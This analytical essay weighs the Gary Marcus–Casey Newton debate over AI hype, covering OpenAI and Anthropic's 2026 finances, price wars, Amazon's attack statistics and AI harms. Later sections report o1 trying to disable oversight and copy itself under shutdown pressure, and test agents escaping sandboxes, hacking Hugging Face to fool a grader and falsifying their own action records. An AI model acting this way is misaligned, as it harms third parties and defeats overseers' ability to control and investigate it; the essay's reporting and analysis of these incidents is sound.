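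Revenue is a better sign than user numbers, since it at least shows that someone thought the product was worth paying for. Anthropic's revenue also avoids the mixing in Newton's list, because the company's main product is Claude, an LLM. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

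Even so, customers can pay for things that don't help them. In his essay of 13 November 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus cited "a raft of studies" that found no return on companies' spending. He also described a "Klarna effect", named after the payments company, in which firms make extravagant claims for AI and then rehire humans. He blamed some of the demand on "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use for its own sake. If customers were mostly buying for these reasons, many should eventually cut back. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in three months. Fashion seems unlikely to explain most of that increase, though the accounts can't show how much it does explain.

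### Marcus's forecasts and the 2026 accounts

In 2023, Marcus warned that generative AI might be a financial "dud". Companies were training similar systems on similar data, so he expected OpenAI to lose its lead, nobody to gain a lasting technical advantage, and price wars to eat up the profits. In March 2024 he turned this into seven short forecasts, which included price wars, very little moat for anyone, modest profits and only modest lasting adoption by companies. In his second reply to Newton that December, he wrote that all seven had "held strong".

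The third quarter of 2026 is a harder test. Anthropic's figures below come from its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports collected in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

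| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50 percent | About 47 percent |
| Operating loss, including stock-based pay | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 percent | 15 percent |

Leaving stock-based pay out of the adjusted margins makes both companies look more profitable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, so the revenue gap is probably narrower than it looks.

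Marcus was right about price wars. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's rebound partly to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. The damage has been limited so far. Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have risen by about $6 billion, so the reductions removed roughly a tenth of the increase.

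He was also right that OpenAI would lose its lead. Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Whether Anthropic has a moat is less certain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users, and that its five largest customers supply about a quarter.

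"Modest" corporate adoption would be a poor description of 2026, but it was a defensible forecast for 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

The two companies differ most in their profits. OpenAI has done almost exactly what Marcus predicted. TechSpot put its 2025 loss at $21 billion, while *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put it at around $38.5 billion. The smaller figure equals $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue, so the larger one must include other charges. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion as it hopes.

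Anthropic is a harder case for Marcus. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then returned to a loss in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, but its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

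Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is even less informative. Most of it, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it recorded the increase as a loss. Over the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

Marcus dismissed the profitable quarter as the product of tokenmaxxing and "heavy subsidies from Musk". A stronger reply would be that the adjusted profits leave out stock-based pay, a real cost to shareholders. Profits are still scarce across the industry, as Marcus predicted, but one of its two leading companies is now close to breaking even while growing very fast.

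### Who gains when prices fall

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some tasks, the cost has fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

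Falling prices are almost pure gain for users, who can do the same work for a fraction of the price or buy a much better model for what they paid last year. But if the price of a task falls 13-fold, the seller has to sell 13 times as many tasks to take in the same money. That need not hurt the company if the cost of running the model falls equally fast, but it also has to recover its training costs, which have been rising. Marcus cited a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop.

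Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training a model and earns one cent on each task after paying to run it. It recovers the money after a trillion tasks. If a rival releases an equally good model and competition cuts the margin to a tenth of a cent, the company needs ten trillion tasks before customers move on to something newer. Marcus had this problem in mind, and it gets worse as more companies learn to make good models.

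OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter, and Anthropic's grew twelvefold. But OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting stock-based pay. Its investors are paying for part of what its customers get, so its sales don't show how many customers would pay the full cost.

### The "unraveling" and the share sale

By November 2026 Marcus believed the reckoning had begun. *The great Generative AI unraveling* listed six-month falls in share prices of 29 percent for the chipmaker Nvidia, 35 percent for Oracle and 54 percent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Marcus wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would "count themselves lucky" to get $1.5 trillion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned, and Marcus expected the company to finance its customers less generously. He conceded that high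 valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he had expected.

Three days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the bubble seemed to have burst. He thought Anthropic would struggle to sell its shares that Thursday during what looked like a crash.

Anthropic sold its shares without apparent difficulty. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Four days later, Nvidia reinstated Huang (NPR, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*), so the change in management that Marcus was counting on may not last.

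This is the strongest evidence against an unraveling, but it doesn't fully refute Marcus. The offer valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the figure he had named, and by early December it was trading at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was still struggling to close a reduced funding round at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two valuations should not be within 20 percent of each other.

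Share prices are also weak evidence for either man because they reflect what investors believe, as did the quarter-trillion dollars of spending that Newton cited. Neither enthusiastic spending in 2024 nor falling share prices in 2026 can prove whether generative AI will be profitable. Marcus relied rather heavily on the falling prices, even though he had spent three years calling the same market irrational.

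At $1.4 trillion, Anthropic is valued at about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and well over 100 times its adjusted operating profit. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps multiplying and the profit margin holds up despite the price war. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the current rate. It can easily afford this if sales grow as they did in the spring, but if growth keeps slowing as it did in the summer, the company could have hundreds of millions of satisfied users and still be unable to pay for the data centers it has ordered.

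## Evidence from harm: must an AI be capable to be dangerous?

Newton thought the skeptics were wrong and were also doing damage. He wrote that telling people "over and over again" that AI was a bubble about to pop left them blind to the harm AI was already causing. Marcus replied that an AI can be overrated and dangerous at the same time, and that some of the danger comes from people relying on systems that don't work.

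Newton's charge is about what readers infer. Someone who hears that AI companies will collapse may conclude that nobody needs to prepare for the technology, although trained models can outlast the companies that made them. Newton wrote in Platformer that he feared a time when anyone could download a model like o1 onto a laptop. But a skeptic can predict the collapse without concluding that preparation is unnecessary. To show that the comfort was dangerous, Newton also needed evidence that capable AI was doing harm.

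### Amazon's 750 million attempts

Newton's main example came from CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer. Moses had told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon was seeing 750 million "attempts" a day, up from about 100 million six or seven months earlier. Newton presented this as a sign that people were using generative AI to try to disrupt critical infrastructure.

The words Newton quoted don't mention AI, but the rest of the interview does. Bownds (2024) reposted it in full in *Amazing.....the AI effect*. When the Journal asked whether the rise was a sign that hackers were using AI, Moses answered "Without a doubt." He said people who once needed software engineers could now ask a computer to do the work, and phishing messages were becoming more convincing, though his team still found errors in every one. His answer confirms that hackers use AI, but it doesn't show that AI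 explains the whole increase. The Journal wrote that he attributed the shift "in part" to AI. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* omitted that qualification and reported that he blamed generative AI for the trend "without a doubt".

CRN's *Amazon Security Chief On Stopping 2.7 Trillion EC2 Attacks* gives a second cause, which is that Amazon had become better at seeing threats. The 750 million come from MadPot, a network of decoy computers that Amazon leaves vulnerable so it can study attackers. Better decoys will record more attempts even if attackers do nothing new. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the 750 million as "interactions with potential threat actors", and CRN reports that Amazon classifies only hundreds of thousands a day as malicious.

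An older report makes the 750 million figure look even weaker. SiliconANGLE's *AWS reveals details of ‘MadPot’ tools used to thwart thousands of cyberattacks* (2023) had already reported more than 100 million interactions a day, about 500,000 of them malicious. If malicious interactions had grown in proportion to the total, Amazon would have counted about 3.75 million of them a day by late 2024. CRN's wording is close to the 2023 account, so it may have repeated an old description, and real attacks may have risen a good deal. But the 750 million figure doesn't show how much they rose, let alone how much of the rise AI caused.

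Newton also called Moses Amazon's chief security officer, but that was Steve Schmidt's title. According to The Stack's *AI is changing security but defenders are still ahead of attackers*, Schmidt thought generative AI was helping defenders more than it was changing what attackers could do, at least for now.

Amazon has since published better evidence for Newton's view. Moses reports that in October and early November 2026, the decoys captured requests from AI agents that attackers were using to run their campaigns, along with some of the agents' working memory. These captures show that AI took part in attacks, which can't be seen from a daily total.

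Newton's other evidence concerned what models might do later. When testers pressed o1 to pursue a goal and led it to expect shutdown or replacement, it tried to disable its oversight in 5 percent of cases and to copy itself over its successor in 2 percent. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reports that without the pressure, the first rate fell below 1 percent and the second to zero. Newton conceded that this was probably no reason to panic. The tests harmed nobody, and they were better evidence of what a model might attempt than of what it could carry out.

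### Harm from weak systems

Marcus replied that few skeptics are known for comforting people, and he accused Newton of a "false dichotomy" between AI that is fake and AI that is dangerous. A system that can't tell what is true can still produce propaganda and deepfakes. A system that often makes things up could end up choosing targets for weapons. Marcus took this prospect seriously because OpenAI had just announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril. He also listed discrimination in employment, insurance and housing, and research suggesting that generative AI can implant false memories.

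Several of the dangers Marcus cites come from AI being good at something, while others come from its errors. A deepfake is harmful because the software imitates a face or a voice well, which doesn't require knowledge of the facts. A targeting system that mistakes a school for a barracks is harmful because it is bad at its job. Marcus is right that AI can be dangerous long before it is generally intelligent, but the dangers that depend on its abilities will probably grow as models improve, as Newton feared.

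Newton gave a partial answer in his original essay, where he wrote that there are "no guarantees in tech" and that most people know search engines and social networks are flawed and adjust how they use them. That answer works fairly well for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but it doesn't help a patient whose insurer uses AI to reject claims, because the patient never chose the system and may not know it exists.

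Karpf drew on a distinction he first made in an April 2023 essay between two ways a technology can be dangerous. It can work as intended but have unexpected results at a much larger scale, or it can spread into critical social systems while its basic flaws remain. He placed Newton's "real and dangerous" camp with people who worry about the first danger, and thought Newton had dismissed those who worry about the second.

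Karpf's example was ShotSpotter, which uses microphones on buildings and utility poles to detect gunfire and tell police where it came from. In 2012 the New York Times covered it as a technology that worked and might therefore threaten privacy. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the sensors had recorded a loud street argument around a fatal shooting. In 2024 the Times reported that an audit had found the system was wasting New York police officers' time. By Karpf's account, its error rates had always been too high, and police departments had spent millions on it, failed to solve crimes and harassed many Black people. He partly blamed tech journalists for believing the marketing.

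The two complaints require different evidence. To judge the threat to privacy, a city needs to know what the microphones pick up besides gunfire, how long the recordings are kept and who can listen to them. To judge whether the product works, it needs to know how many alerts officers could match to a shooting and how many shootings the sensors missed. A city can limit or ban surveillance that is too effective, but a faulty product calls for independent tests before the city signs a contract and a way to cancel afterwards. Making the product more accurate may even worsen the threat to privacy. Better sensors would send police to fewer false alarms, but they would not help the people whose argument was recorded, and more cities would want to buy them.

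Karpf thought autonomous weapons that worked would be bad, but he also wanted reporters to ask whether the armed drones of Anduril founder Palmer Luckey did work. He thought faulty drones at a border would be a disaster under a government indifferent to casualties. An AI can clearly be dangerous without being very capable. But Newton's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because a critic who collects only AI's failures, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", will struggle to notice harm from the things AI does well.

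Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, describes a harm that depends on neither. He argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry and leaves the public little say over how AI develops, not because it misdescribes the technology. On this view, better information about error rates won't be enough, and people have to organize against the industry. That is a reasonable account of who gains from hype, but a city deciding whether to renew a contract still has to find out whether the product works.

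### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards and made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The test conditions were artificial, as they were with o1, but this time the models broke into a real company's systems.

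OpenAI first believed that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, and Newton repeated this. He corrected himself after two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published a report in August. Newton (2026) explained in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the agents could already work out the answers. They expected an automated grader to check how they had found the answers, though it never did, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the grader.

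Neither of Karpf's categories quite covers this case, because the harm required agents that were both highly capable and wrong about their situation. Less capable models would not have got out, and better-informed ones would not have had this reason to attack.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their actions. In three to six cases, an agent briefly considered alerting a human to misconduct, but none did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so her figure is best read as a sign of how alarmed a well-informed person was. The falsified records are more solid evidence, and they bear directly on whether companies can investigate the next incident.

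Newton (2026) noted in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments, as OpenAI's had, and had compromised at least three organizations. Anthropic had hired METR to investigate those incidents too.

### Newton's "AI denialism"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Newton wrote about the public's reaction in his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*. He opened by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He then answered three arguments that ordinary users, not Marcus, had made in replies to his posts on Bluesky.

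One user called the attack a marketing pitch. Newton thought this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and attracted the attention of law enforcement. Other facts also make a publicity stunt unlikely. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked OpenAI for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging reporters' questions about the hack.

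But a company can advertise a real accident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI boasted of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in that statement and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Newton considered this possibility and doubted that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the risk of an uncontrollable model. He is probably right, but that doesn't answer Hutchins, whose point was about how OpenAI told the story. By September Newton was calling AI companies "flawed messengers" who could reasonably be accused of marketing and of shifting blame.

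Another user argued that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the prompt. Newton replied that the labs are responsible for their models and also don't fully control them. This is convincing as an answer about risk, because Hugging Face had to repair its systems whether or not the models had intentions in any deep sense. But the user was partly right about the prompt, which Newton didn't address. OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

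Definitions matter more here than Newton allowed when he complained that AI denialists are obsessed with them. Hutchins noted that the crime is *knowingly* hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If the company had no such intent and the law doesn't recognize intent in a model, it is unclear who committed an offense. Anyone who wants AI companies held responsible for such attacks will have to settle that question.

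A third user wrote that the model wasn't sentient and had merely learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton called this beside the point and argued that people should worry more if stories about rogue AI teach models to go rogue. This is his best reply, because explaining where a behavior came from doesn't make it harmless. The explanation might suggest a remedy, such as changing the training data, but the user offered it as a reason not to worry.

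Newton's replies mostly succeed against opponents he found in his mentions. He saw all three arguments as "invitations to stop thinking about AI", which seems fair. But that description would not fit Marcus well, since he had been writing about AI's dangers for years.

### Resistance and denial

Others besides Newton used this kind of label. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued in February that the left had persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI at the same time. In September The Nation, itself a left-wing magazine, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) and told readers in the summary to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

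The linguist Emily Bender had objected to the word months earlier in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, published on 13 January 2026 in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She wrote that AI boosters had found a new tactic "to attempt to erase the work of people who are resisting" AI as a project. The distinction in her title is sound. A nurse who refuses to let a chatbot advise patients may know exactly what it can do, and calling her a denier mistakes a disagreement about what is desirable for ignorance of the facts. Bender (2026) also argued that month that "AI" lumps together separate systems, for protein folding, chess, translation and chat, and so creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. If she is right, it is hard to say what an "AI denialist" denies.

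But some resisters also dispute the facts. After the summer's incidents, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, offered a reading list to people whose friends and relatives wanted "some reassurance". They called the new alarm a "hype hurricane" and treated it as essentially Big Tech's story. They argued that doomers and boosters are alike because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

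This comes closer to what Newton meant by "phony comforts" than anything he quoted from Marcus in 2024. Bender and her co-authors have a point that warning people nobody can stop AI also discourages them from trying. But the METR investigators described something that had already happened, and an AI can act without supervision and do damage whether or not the industry profits from saying so.

### From a regulator to a slowdown

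In 2024 Newton and Marcus both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and Marcus also wanted a global treaty. In late July 2026, Newton called the news from OpenAI a "red-alert moment for AI regulation". At the end of August he suggested that lawmakers should perhaps listen to people in the industry who were asking for a slowdown. In September he welcomed Congress's interest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

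By then Marcus was arguing for a boycott of generative AI, which would need no new law. His post *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* appeared on 24 October. He had never treated the weaknesses of LLMs as a reason to leave them alone, and he and Newton still agreed that outside pressure was needed. They differed more over what they feared. Newton's columns were increasingly about agents escaping human control, while Marcus had based his 2024 case on misuse and unreliability.

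Neither remedy fits the July attack well. A regulator that only approved products for sale would not have examined the prototype, because OpenAI didn't plan to sell it. Customers can't boycott an unreleased model either, though they can reduce the revenue that pays for the next one. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches a "critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When Newton asked whether this model had reached that level, OpenAI didn't respond. He also pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much as it eventually did.

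An effective regulator would therefore need authority over tests inside the companies and would have to choose its restrictions carefully. According to Newton, the Trump administration had made AI companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself, it could not use the leading American models and turned to Chinese ones. OpenAI, meanwhile, had loosened its models' restrictions for the test.
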